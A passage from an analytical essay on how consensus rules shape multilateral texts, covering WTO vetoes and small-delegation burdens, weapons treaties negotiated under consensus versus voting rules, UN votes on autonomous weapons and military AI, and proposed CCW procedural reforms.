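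The main example is the end of the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO. A negotiator writing in The Wilson Quarterly (2015) recalls "literally round-the-clock sessions" in early December 1993, before 116 participants finished the substantive talks on 15 December. Many developing countries accepted rules on patents and services that they had resisted for years, and fatigue does not explain why. The United States and the European Community planned to withdraw from the old GATT and join the WTO, whose members had to accept nearly all the agreements as one package. A government that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. The planned withdrawal made refusal worse for these countries, and they accepted a stronger text, as the blocking state did in the earlier numerical example.

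Members have not closed a round since, and several later cases went against the large economies. In July 2014, India blocked the final legal step in adopting a customs agreement that ministers had approved seven months earlier. It wanted firmer protection for its public food stocks, and in November it got a clarification that its existing protection would last until members agreed on a permanent solution.

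India went further at the Abu Dhabi conference in 2024. It refused to let 126 members add to the WTO's rules an agreement they had finished on making foreign investment easier, which would bind only them. Van den Bossche explains that India opposes negotiations that not all members have approved, and wants members to settle older Doha issues before taking up new ones. The group was larger than the 125 members needed for a three-quarters majority of the WTO, but the treaty requires consensus for this kind of decision. South Africa and Türkiye later joined India, and in February 2025 the three and a few others blocked an agreement on electronic commerce among 66 members.

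The United States has used its veto to stop appeals in trade disputes by blocking the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body. The body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. In April 2025 Colombia made the 86th proposal to start appointing judges, and by Van den Bossche's count 157 of the 166 members supported it. In 2021 the United States also blocked the agenda of a dispute settlement meeting to keep Venezuela from obtaining a panel on American sanctions. Russia used a similar tactic at the CCW in 2026.

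These cases support only part of Steinberg's argument. He was right that members with the same formal veto differ in their power to use it, since no small economy led any of these blockades. But he also explained how powerful members get agreements through a consensus body, and they have mostly lost that ability. I think this is because they can no longer put pressure on others by leaving. In 1994, a government that refused the package would have lost its old treaty rights with its largest customers. If 126 members now apply an investment agreement among themselves, India keeps all its WTO rights and loses almost nothing by refusing.

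Even the United States' partial departure from the WTO has not produced a new bargain. Goldstein and Sykes trace this "informal exit" partly to frustration with decisions by consensus. Steinberg argued that the consensus rule served powerful members, but the United States, the most powerful of them, no longer seems to think it does.

### Small missions and their fears

Data on staffing in Geneva are better for the WTO than for the CCW, though they are old. In 2002 developing countries had an average of 3.81 delegates there for WTO work, and some had none, according to the South Centre (2013), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. In *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, a study for the Commonwealth Secretariat, Jones, Deere-Birkbeck and Woods (2010) counted 30 members or observers without a permanent mission to the WTO in 2006, 20 of them small states. The WTO still held a briefing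 week for governments without missions in June 2024, and nearly 20 people from ten countries attended, according to its article *Geneva Week invites participants to delve into recent developments in international trade* (2024).

Poverty is only part of the explanation. Of the 20 small states without a mission, 19 had one at the UN in New York and 16 had one in Brussels. Many depended more on European aid and trade preferences than on anything the WTO was likely to decide, so it was reasonable for them to post their few diplomats elsewhere.

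Jones and colleagues also surveyed officials from small states and interviewed 35 negotiators and ambassadors. Of the 62 people who answered a question about Geneva, 17 said their country had nobody there working full time on trade negotiations, and another 26 said it had one or two. Some respondents came from the same country, so these figures are not shares of countries. The six WTO members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States shared a technical mission. When the WTO reviewed their trade policies in 2007, Saint Lucia's minister gave five presentations, three of them for governments that had sent no minister.

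The survey contains the most direct evidence of attrition tactics in any of these negotiations. The most frequent complaint about larger countries was strict deadlines, which 43 of 65 respondents said those countries "often" imposed on them.

The interviews took place in 2008, when many of the governments were negotiating with the European Union outside the WTO, so some answers probably describe those talks. The study relied on respondents' accounts of what they had experienced or perceived and did not compare drafts to see what had been lost. Eleven interviewees described deadlines combined with the threat of trade sanctions, and in those cases it is hard to know whether the lack of time or the threat caused the harm.

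Fear of retaliation could matter more than time. Of 61 respondents involved in negotiations, 35 often worried about losing trade preferences and 25 about losing aid. Negotiators said threats did not need to be spoken, because everyone understood that if a government was difficult in one negotiation, its partners might be difficult in another. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) makes the same point in legal terms, that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto.

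A diplomat who stays silent because she fears for her country's aid budget may be well rested and understand the text exactly. A second diplomat or an extra day would not help her. In the earlier table of signs, silence from a phrase's defenders is a possible sign of attrition, but fear would produce the same record. The threats matter less in the CCW, where no one is negotiating over market access, but governments that depend on a military power for aid or security may stay silent for similar reasons.

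Some of a delegation's weaknesses originate in its own capital. Jones and Deere Birkbeck (2011), in a briefing also called *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, reported that 22 of 31 negotiators lacked clearly defined priorities. More than half of those surveyed received feedback from their capital only sometimes, rarely or almost never. One Geneva negotiator said he based his statements on his own experience rather than his government's position. Even a large delegation cannot easily recognise which late amendments harm it if it has no instructions.

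A few small governments have done well with few staff. Benin had eight officials working part time on multilateral trade, and at Cancún two or three African negotiators faced several hundred Americans. But Benin's ambassador, Samuel Amehou, visited every delegation in Geneva, and with Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali he made cotton subsidies one of the main issues of the Doha Round. This diplomacy could not overcome American objections, and by 2010 it had brought promises of aid but no cut in American subsidies.

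Barbados had a simpler way to reduce the risk of consenting by absence. Its diplomats agreed with those of a few other countries, including Mauritius and Singapore, to phone one another when a discussion threatened the interests of someone who was not in the room.

### What overtime changed, from 2022 to 2026

The Geneva conference of June 2022 was due to end on a Wednesday but closed before dawn on the Friday. It produced the Geneva package, which included an agreement on fishing subsidies and a decision on patents for Covid-19 vaccines. Two changes in the texts help separate the veto effect from the attrition effect.

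The draft fisheries agreement that ministers received on arrival contained three main sets of rules. One banned subsidies for illegal fishing and another restricted subsidies for fishing depleted stocks. A third would have limited the much larger subsidies that help fleets grow too big. India, among others, wanted long exemptions from the third set, including one of 25 years for developing countries. The adopted agreement omitted the third set and committed members to keep negotiating. It will end if members do not adopt comprehensive rules within four years of its entry into force, unless the General Council decides otherwise.

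In this case, the deleted words have not returned even though negotiators have had more time. The agreement entered into force in September 2025, which gives members until September 2029 to agree on the missing section. But in September 2026, more than four years after the deletion, members held a week of fisheries talks mainly to find a way to restart negotiations in 2027, according to Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026). The long night in Geneva probably determined when members gave up on the missing section, but they gave up because their governments disagreed.

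The main dispute over the vaccine decision was which countries could use it. An earlier draft offered two options in square brackets. One would have excluded any developing country that had exported more than a tenth of the world's vaccine doses in 2021, which meant China. The other encouraged developing countries able to make vaccines to opt out voluntarily. Members adopted a version of the voluntary wording, and China announced that it would not use the decision. The two governments most concerned, the United States and China, both had large, expert delegations, so this looks like ordinary bargaining under a deadline.

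The Abu Dhabi conference of 2024 also ran over, from 29 February into 2 March. Its most consequential late decision concerned the e-commerce moratorium, a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software, which members had renewed since 1998. India, Indonesia and South Africa wanted to be free to charge these duties. Ministers extended the moratorium until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and specified that it would then expire. Opponents had accepted the extension in exchange for this automatic expiry.

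The next conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and closed on 30 March 2026, a day late. *Trade: Members remain divided on how to reform the WTO* (Kanth, 2025) had reported the previous October that the United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent. Instead it lapsed. The United States had been able to stop appeals by refusing to appoint judges, but it needed everyone else's consent to keep the moratorium, so this time the moratorium's opponents had the advantage of being able to wait.

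### Autumn 2026

At the end of the Yaoundé meeting, the director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, announced a new, more nimble way of working. Six months later she told ambassadors that the pace of negotiations had been "relatively modest". In Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026), Peter Ungphakorn, a former WTO official, found no real progress in any official negotiation for at least two years.

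Members nevertheless had a full timetable between 18 September and 6 October, with a series of sessions on WTO reform, a week of fisheries talks, an agriculture meeting, a review of all negotiations and a General Council meeting. The agriculture meeting and the fisheries talks fell in the same week, during the reform sessions. Several small delegations complained at the General Council that there were too many reform meetings, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The chair, Clare Kelly of New Zealand, promised to look again at the schedule, although members had already designated November a "reform month".

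The WTO talks burden small missions, but the missions have not yet lost any wording as a result, because members have not agreed on any. Ungphakorn attributes the lack of progress mainly to governments being too busy with wars, energy prices and changing tariffs to make concessions at the WTO. Fewer meetings would help small delegations but would not give larger ones a reason to compromise.

Agreements among only some members have become a separate dispute. The e-commerce agreement now has 67 participants, and Okonjo-Iweala agreed to be its depositary, the official who keeps the original text and records which governments have joined. The United States objected that she had no authority to do so while other members were blocking the agreement's entry into the WTO's rules. The EU disagreed. The investment agreement had grown to 128 participants but was also still blocked, although India circulated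 a paper in September on safeguards for such agreements, which may mean it is now willing to discuss terms. The General Council meeting ended on 6 October without a decision on reform or the lapsed moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Article IX does not appear to prevent a vote on extending the moratorium. Members have avoided voting because governments on several sides of these disputes prefer the veto. In May 2024, Singapore, Switzerland and seven other members proposed a promise to use consensus "responsibly". The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group rejected any such qualification and called the consensus principle "non-negotiable". These groups include many of the poorest and most thinly staffed delegations, so their position suggests they do not think consensus mainly helps others to outlast them. They regard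 it as protection against larger economies. The United States supported more tolerance on procedural matters but continued to block the appointment of judges.

Van den Bossche would keep consensus for new obligations but consider voting when a member abuses its veto over procedure, such as the agenda or the choice of a chair. Others have hoped that the mere possibility of a vote would encourage compromise, and *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* recommends a "visible shadow of a vote" for that purpose. But the WTO has held almost no votes in thirty years, so a member that refuses to compromise has little reason to expect that the others will outvote it.

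Changing the rule would be harder still. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, notes that an amendment to Article IX needs acceptance by every member, including those that use their vetoes most. Australia argues that no amendment is needed because members can already lawfully vote when consensus fails. That is persuasive for ordinary decisions, but not for adding the investment or e-commerce agreements, where the treaty requires consensus. Even where a vote is allowed, someone would have to call it and a majority would have to take part, as in the CCW.

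## Weapons texts written under voting rules or by volunteers

WTO members hardly ever use their right to vote, but governments that wanted stricter limits on weapons have several times left a forum that required consensus, or taken a blocked text to one that decides by vote. The results come closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the CCW's own record, because many of the same states dealt with the same weapons under different rules.

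### Two texts on landmines

Between September 1995 and May 1996, the CCW's parties spent six weeks of conference time revising their protocol on landmines. The revised text still lets armies use anti-personnel mines, but every such mine must contain enough metal for a detector to find it. Mines laid outside fenced and guarded areas must also self-destruct, at least nine in ten of them within 30 days. A government could postpone these requirements for nine years.

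In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines completely. Austria drafted the treaty, and delegates settled the text in Oslo in September 1997, in under three weeks. Their rules let two thirds of the participants adopt a text if consensus failed. The United States demanded several changes, including an exception for mines in Korea and a definition that would have excluded the small mines it scatters around its anti-tank mines. The chair, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, gave the American delegation an extra day to find support. It found too little and withdrew its proposals, and the others adopted the treaty without a vote. Under Article 1, a party must never "under any circumstances" use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines.

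The American delegation was expert and still negotiating at the end, so attrition doesn't explain why it lost. In the CCW, it could have kept the Korean exception or blocked the text by refusing to agree, but in Oslo it needed about a third of the delegations on its side.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel all accepted the CCW's revised protocol, but none of these military powers has joined the stronger Ottawa treaty.

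### Cluster munitions, and a veto by the other side

A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In November 2006 the CCW's Review Conference could not agree to negotiate on them. Norway started separate talks, and in February 2007, 46 governments promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. A twelve-day conference in Dublin produced the text in May 2008. Its rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, but nobody called one, and delegates agreed on the wording two days before the scheduled end.

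The treaty bans all cluster munitions except those with fewer than ten submunitions that can each find and attack a single target and that meet limits on weight and reliability. It also lets parties fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, which several American allies, including Britain, Australia and Japan, had insisted on. These countries had no veto in Dublin, but they got the clause by threatening to stay out, because the other states wanted their signatures.

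States in the CCW meanwhile kept negotiating for four years. The draft protocol before the 2011 Review Conference would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones, giving states up to twelve years to meet some of the conditions. The United States pressed hardest for it, and other states with large stockpiles, such as Russia, China and India, were broadly willing to accept it. On the last day, Costa Rica read a statement on behalf of 50 states rejecting the draft, and the conference ended without a protocol.

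Those 50 states used the consensus rule the same way the military powers have used it on autonomous weapons. They feared that a second, weaker text would make the weapon seem acceptable again. Blocking it carried little risk for them because the 2008 treaty, which many of them had already joined, would still be in place if the talks failed. In November 2026, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had no existing treaty to fall back on.

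### One arms trade text, two decision rules

The clearest of these cases is a treaty on exports of conventional weapons. In 2009 the UN General Assembly called a conference to write the treaty and required it to decide by consensus, the United States' condition for taking part. The conference met for four weeks in July 2012. On the last day the United States asked for more time, Russia supported the request, and the talks ended without an agreed text.

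States tried again to agree on the Arms Trade Treaty over nine working days in March 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Mexico argued that no rule defined consensus and that the conference could adopt the treaty anyway, but Russia opposed this. Five days later the sponsors put the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

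The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote without changing a clause of the text that had failed under consensus. The new rule allowed the treaty to pass but came too late to affect the wording, which negotiators had written knowing that any state could block it. For example, the United States did not want to track ammunition, so the treaty makes states assess ammunition exports but leaves ammunition out of the duties to keep records and prevent diversion to illegal users. The Assembly's majority could have reopened that compromise but chose not to, probably because it hoped the United States would join. The United States signed in 2013 and renounced its signature in 2019. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020. Russia and India have not joined.

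The Assembly had adopted a blocked treaty before. In 1996 India stopped the Conference on Disarmament from adopting a ban on nuclear tests, so Australia took the text to New York, where the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and India, as one of them, can still block it by not ratifying.

### Nuclear weapons

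States have long discussed nuclear disarmament at the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which can vote on substance but in practice adopt final documents by consensus. The four-week conference in 2010 expressed "deep concern" about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to agree on a final document.

In December 2016 the General Assembly called a separate conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons under the Assembly's rules, which let two thirds of those voting adopt a text. The conference met for one week in March 2017 and about three more in June and July. Its president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, wrote a first draft that banned the use of nuclear weapons. Delegations then added a ban on threatening to use them, so the text grew stronger during the talks, while the CCW's drafts grew weaker in 2026.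 The conference adopted the text by 122 votes to 1 on its last scheduled day. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against it.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined. More than 70 other states have.

| Subject and forum | Rule | Time at the negotiating conference | Key clause | Military powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines, CCW, 1996 | Consensus | 6 weeks | Mines must be detectable, and some must self-destruct | US, Russia, China, India joined |
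| Mines, Oslo, 1997 | Two-thirds vote possible | Under 3 weeks | Complete ban | None of these four |
| Cluster munitions, CCW, 2011 | Consensus | 2 weeks, after 4 years of expert talks | Draft ban on pre-1980 stocks | No text adopted |
| Cluster munitions, Dublin, 2008 | Two-thirds vote possible | 12 days | Ban with a narrow exception | None of these four |
| Arms trade, UN conferences, 2012 and 2013 | Consensus | About 6 weeks | Weaker rules for ammunition | No text adopted |
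| Arms trade, General Assembly, 2013 | Majority vote | 1 sitting | The same | China joined in 2020 |
| Nuclear weapons, review conference, 2010 | Consensus in practice | 4 weeks | "Deep concern" about use | US, Russia, China took part |
| Nuclear weapons, UN conference, 2017 | Two-thirds vote | About 4 weeks | Ban on use and threat of use | None of these four |

The stronger texts did not take longer to negotiate. The mine ban took half as much conference time as the CCW's revision, so more meeting days would probably not have made the CCW texts as strong as the others.

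### Votes on autonomous weapons and military AI

Every year since 2023, Austria and other sponsors have brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on the resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
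| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, autumn 2026 | 163 | – | – |

The 2023 figures come from Human Rights Watch (2024), and the 2025 figures come from Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026). The latest count is in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

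Votes in favour rose from 152 to 166 mostly because more states voted. The share of voting states in favour was 91 per cent in 2023, 90 per cent in 2024 and 93 per cent in 2025. Opposition changed more than support. The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 but against it in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea. China abstained in 2025. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli shifts partly to the change of administration in Washington and to greater geopolitical tension.

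In a recorded vote, no state can use another's objection to conceal its own position, so Türkiye and Poland had to show in 2025 that they would not support the text.

Voting is also easier for thinly staffed missions, because a delegation that misses the committee vote can still vote in the plenary. In November 2024 the First Committee approved the resolution with 161 votes, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reported. Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada joined the supporters in the plenary vote a month later, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post.

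Voting is also fast. The First Committee dealt with eight texts on conventional weapons in 21 votes on the morning it approved the first autonomous weapons resolution, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). On one day in December 2024, the full Assembly adopted 72 disarmament texts with nearly 200 recorded votes, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Because votes are so quick, a delegation cannot wear down the majority by staying late. But a two-person mission still needs instructions on nearly 200 votes, and sponsors negotiate the wording beforehand in informal meetings that favour well-staffed missions.

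The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) differs in wording from the CCW's texts on points where states' objections are known. It affirms that the UN Charter, the law of armed conflict and international human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States had resisted the reference to human rights law in Geneva and voted against the Assembly's text, but the reference stayed in.

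But the resolution is not binding, and its main request is that the CCW's parties finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The majority used its votes to return the subject to a forum where opponents could block it. The 2024 resolution had gone a little further by ordering two days of consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. Bruun and colleagues note that every UN member has a mission in New York, while some have none in Geneva. Most states at the consultations still preferred the CCW.

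South Korea and the Netherlands sponsor a separate resolution on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. In 2024 the First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States switched to voting against it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The committee still approved the text by 166 votes to 5, and the full Assembly by 167 to 5.

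The text that Washington rejected was mild, and its main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Resolutions that place more demands on particular states get less support. Klare reports that the committee passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which calls on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

A vote could set up the exchanges but not compel states to attend. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States stayed away in June 2026. Russia attended, argued that any further dialogue should work by consensus, and proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission, where one state can block any outcome. The United States had just kept that body from meeting formally by opposing an agenda item on emerging technologies. In October 2026 the First Committee backed the military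 AI resolution for a third year, with 171 states in favour and a new provision for a "structured dialogue" (Nguyen 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, South Korean government website).

### Declarations that states may sign or ignore

The Netherlands began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The hosts circulate a non-binding declaration, and each government decides whether to endorse it, so no government can veto the text.

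About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first declaration in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. BTW Media's *US and China Opt Out of Military AI Principles at Global Summit* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed, but the United States and China did not.

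BTW Media links the fall in signatories to the content of the Spanish declaration, which set out clearer principles on human control, chains of command and risk assessment than the earlier ones. If so, the declaration faced the same trade-off between strength and membership as the treaties, even though no state had a veto. This explanation fits China and the United States less well. China had already declined the Seoul text. The United States refused to sign three months after turning against the much vaguer UN resolution, so a change of policy explains its decision better than a change of wording.

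The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments would prefer shared restraint but each fears being the only one to practise it. If he is right, removing the veto doesn't solve the problem, because a state that fears its rivals will not sign. A government with no intention of restraint can also use this fear as an excuse for not signing.

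### Is a stronger text worth less without the main users?

Some invented numbers help test the objection that a treaty is worth less without the main military powers. Suppose that, on the earlier scale from 0 to 10, a consensus text scores 2 and binds everyone, while a treaty by volunteers scores 8 but binds states responsible for only 20 per cent of the weapon's use. Multiplying strength by the share of use covered gives 2 for the consensus text and 1.6 for the treaty, so the objection narrowly holds. The two would be equal if the treaty also led the states outside it to behave as though a text of strength 0.5 bound them. The answer therefore depends on how much such treaties change the way outsiders behave.

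Landmines provide the best evidence that these treaties influence countries that don't join them. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Open trade in them has nearly stopped. The United States, which has not joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, has hardly used any since 1991, and in 2014 it promised to limit their use to Korea. But it had halted exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so public revulsion at the weapon may have led to both the treaty and the restraint.

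The timing is more suggestive for cluster munitions. In June 2008, weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon promised to stop using its unreliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016 and blamed a political climate that made sales hard to approve.

Governments abandoned much of this restraint when they thought they needed the weapons. The Pentagon dropped its 2018 deadline in 2017. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Russia has mined large areas of Ukraine since 2022, and fear of Russia then led Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland to leave the Ottawa treaty. States outside a treaty can thus influence its members as well. Nobody has shown that the 2017 nuclear weapons treaty changed the arsenal or doctrine of any nuclear-armed state.

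Autonomous weapons look more like the hard cases. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Human operators still guide many drones, but armies that value them so highly will be reluctant to give up their autonomous successors just because other states have signed a treaty.

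The two kinds of text can also coexist, so the choice between them is less stark than the objection implies. The CCW's mine protocol remained in force after the Ottawa treaty, and the military powers are still bound by it. With the invented numbers, that combination is worth 3.2, more than either text alone. With cluster munitions, the 50 states vetoed the weaker text, and the largest holders are bound by no specific rule on the weapon. Whether those states were right depends on how far a protocol full of exceptions would have restrained anyone in Ukraine, which nobody can check.

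### Who chose the room

These comparisons overstate what a voting rule does by itself, because governments choose forums whose rules suit them. Most states at the Ottawa and Dublin conferences already wanted a ban, and a government had to endorse a declaration committing it to that aim to take full part in Dublin. These states would probably have written a strong text even under consensus, and neither conference held a vote. Just Security notes that major military powers likewise prefer the CCW because its consensus rule suits them.

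Autonomous weapons also differ from landmines. By the time supporters of a mine ban left the CCW, mines had been maiming civilians for decades, hospitals could count the victims, and several generals had said publicly that armies could manage without mines. Few people can identify a victim of a fully autonomous weapon, and generals are asking for more of these weapons.

The American demands in Oslo and the arms trade vote are least affected by this bias. In Oslo the United States made much the same demands it had defended in other forums, but it could not block the text there and its demands failed. The arms trade text moved from consensus to a majority vote within a week, with nearly the same states taking part. In both cases, states that could have blocked a text under consensus could not do so under voting rules, and the outcome did not depend on how many diplomats a government had sent.

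Extra forums also require more diplomats. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" among states of all sizes, after a run of UN working groups on subjects such as cyber operations and outer space. A ministry that already sends one diplomat to the CCW must now also staff the General Assembly's exchanges on military AI and the next REAIM summit, in Nairobi in April 2027. A majority can escape one government's veto by moving a subject to a forum with different rules, but its poorer members may then have more meetings than they can attend.

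## Procedural reforms and the evidence for each

Governments, campaigners and scholars have proposed many changes to the way the CCW negotiates, but its parties have tried few of them. Some proposals would help delegations that are short of people or time. Others would make it harder for one state to block a decision, which matters when a government would refuse the text even without fatigue or time pressure.

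### Freezing the text on the last day

A ban on new wording in the last 24 hours of a negotiation would limit delegations to phrases they had all already read. The UN General Assembly has a milder rule. Its committees generally do not discuss a proposal unless delegations received it by the previous day, though the chair may make an exception for amendments.

Before the March 2026 session, the GGE's Chair, Robert in den Bosch, urged delegations not to suggest new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will. He could not compel them to comply, and in September delegations were still removing clauses on the last night.

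In a five-day session that ends at 6 pm on Friday, a 24-hour freeze would start at 6 pm on Thursday and remove six of the 30 official hours from drafting. Because negotiators tend to settle at deadlines, many concessions would probably move to Thursday afternoon. That would still help, because officials in African and European capitals are still at work then.

But most of the known losses in September were deletions, which a ban on new words would not have prevented. A Chair could extend the ban to deletions, although a state could still refuse the whole report over a word it rejects. The wider ban might deter minor objections. A delegation that mildly dislikes "ethical considerations" can now ask for the phrase to be removed at midnight with almost no consequences, but it might not sink three years of work over it. The risk is that a delegation would do so, and Russia had already said that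 ending without recommendations would be no tragedy.

The rolling text rests on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", as the GGE on LAWS put it in December 2025. This protects a delegation that gave way on one paragraph in return for another, but it also lets any delegation reopen a paragraph on the last night, even if the group settled it months before. A Chair could ask delegations to reopen settled paragraphs only in writing, by a set date and with a reason. That would preserve most trades, and the GGE does not seem to have tried it.

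### Closing at six o'clock

The CCW's official day has two sittings, from 10:00 to 13:00 and from 15:00 to 18:00, according to the timetable for its 2025 annual meeting (UN, 2025). The November 2026 Review Conference ran about 11 hours past its scheduled end, adding more than a third to its 30 official hours. The words "protocol", "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the text during the extra hours.

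If the President had closed the conference at six, the majority would have kept those words on the screen but lost the GGE, because the conference had adopted nothing. A fixed closing hour therefore works only if unfinished business returns automatically at the next session. The climate talks have such a rule, and Chatterjee and Kung report that the parties applied it to three items in Antalya, including the programme on cutting emissions. The conference still ran far over time, largely because of a cover decision that had no agenda item. More than a decade ago, the UNFCCC's implementation body recommended that meetings end by 6 pm, but delegates have routinely ignored the recommendation in the final days.

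The main objection is that a fixed hour rewards stalling, because a government that wants no text only has to keep talking until six. This objection seems decisive in the last session of a mandate, and the Bilkent experiment supports it, since tight deadlines there mainly produced more failures. The objection is much weaker in an earlier session, because the talks resume a few months later and the stalling state gains only a delay. The GGE's present work runs until 2028, so closing on time in 2027 would do the majority little harm.

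### More days in fewer rooms

The proposals before the Review Conference differed in how much negotiating time they provided. A draft mandate by Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, provided for 15 negotiating days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The seven states that wanted a faster process asked for 25 days over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The GGE had met for 30 formal days in the previous three years, by its Chair's count in a UN transcript.

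Extra days can build support for a text. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 at the start of the March 2026 session to over 70 by the end of that week, after a group of African states and others joined. Some of these governments had probably decided beforehand, but the session gave them an occasion to say so. Extra days have done much less to persuade the states that object. The GGE had twenty days in 2021 and still could not recommend a mandate.

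Which delegations bear the burden of extra meeting time depends on how the organisers schedule it. The seven-state plan averaged about eight meeting days per trip to Geneva, compared with five under the GGE's 2026 timetable, so experts who fly in would spend less on airfare per meeting day. Informal consultations between sessions favour governments with a mission in Geneva, but they compete with a small mission's other work, as the WTO's reform meetings do.

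Holding all the drafting in one room would help a lone delegate more than extra days would. The GGE's formal sittings already run one at a time, so the reform would mean moving the evening consultations into official hours and ending side meetings on the text. Drafting would be slower. Chairs use small groups because a hundred delegations cannot polish a sentence together. A compromise would let small groups suggest wording but allow changes to the draft only in the main room.

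### A record of who changed what

Delegations cannot defend a phrase if they do not know when it was removed or who wanted it removed. Official records have been slow to appear. The UN's *Summary record of the 10th meeting* (2008), which covers the closing afternoon of the 2006 Review Conference, is dated 20 months later. Automatic transcripts are available much sooner, but they cover only public meetings, and delegates settle disputed wording outside them.

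Recording the closed sessions would fill the gap, but it might make diplomats less willing to offer concessions. A diplomat can withdraw a concession she suggested in private, but may have to explain it to her minister if it is on the record. The closed talks on the 2023 mandate, which went better than most, support this objection. But CCW sessions are not always made private to encourage compromise. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that the 2024 annual meeting went informal because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if observers faced restrictions.

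A change log would avoid most of this difficulty. The Chair's staff would number and timestamp each draft and list every deletion and addition, with or without the name of the delegation that asked for it. The discussion would stay private. In September 2026, an absent delegation could have learned more from even an anonymous log than from the public documents, which include no draft from the last night.

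### Travel money, shared lawyers and remote seats

Travel funds have the clearest mechanism of these reforms, but they would help the fewest delegations because most of the smallest ones consist of diplomats who already live in Geneva. Paying for a substitute to cover their other subjects during a GGE week would probably help these diplomats more. Whoever pays also gains some influence over who attends, so a pooled fund is safer than a grant from one interested government.

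Shared legal teams look more efficient than larger delegations. In the earlier example, four lawyers could check all 40 amendments in ten hours for any number of governments. Adding two people to each of the 21 smallest delegations in the 2025 sample would take 42 people. Similar services include the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which advises developing countries on trade disputes, and volunteer lawyers who answer questions from poor countries' delegates during climate conferences. Nobody seems to have measured whether these services changed the wording of a text.

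A shared lawyer can point out that an amendment weakens a paragraph, but she cannot decide for a government whether that matters. The states sharing her would also have to trust her with their real positions. The arrangement suits groups that already agree on most of the subject, such as the six Latin American governments that worked together in 2018.

Remote participation would let a lawyer in Nairobi or Lima follow the talks without travelling. The most reasonable objection in 2020 was that a state could lose its connection and miss its chance to object. Letting officials at home listen while the delegate in the room keeps the right to speak would address that. UN Web TV already lets people listen remotely to public sittings. Extending this access to closed drafting would raise the same fears as recording, and a government that dislikes the format could block it.

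### AI tools that track and explain amendments

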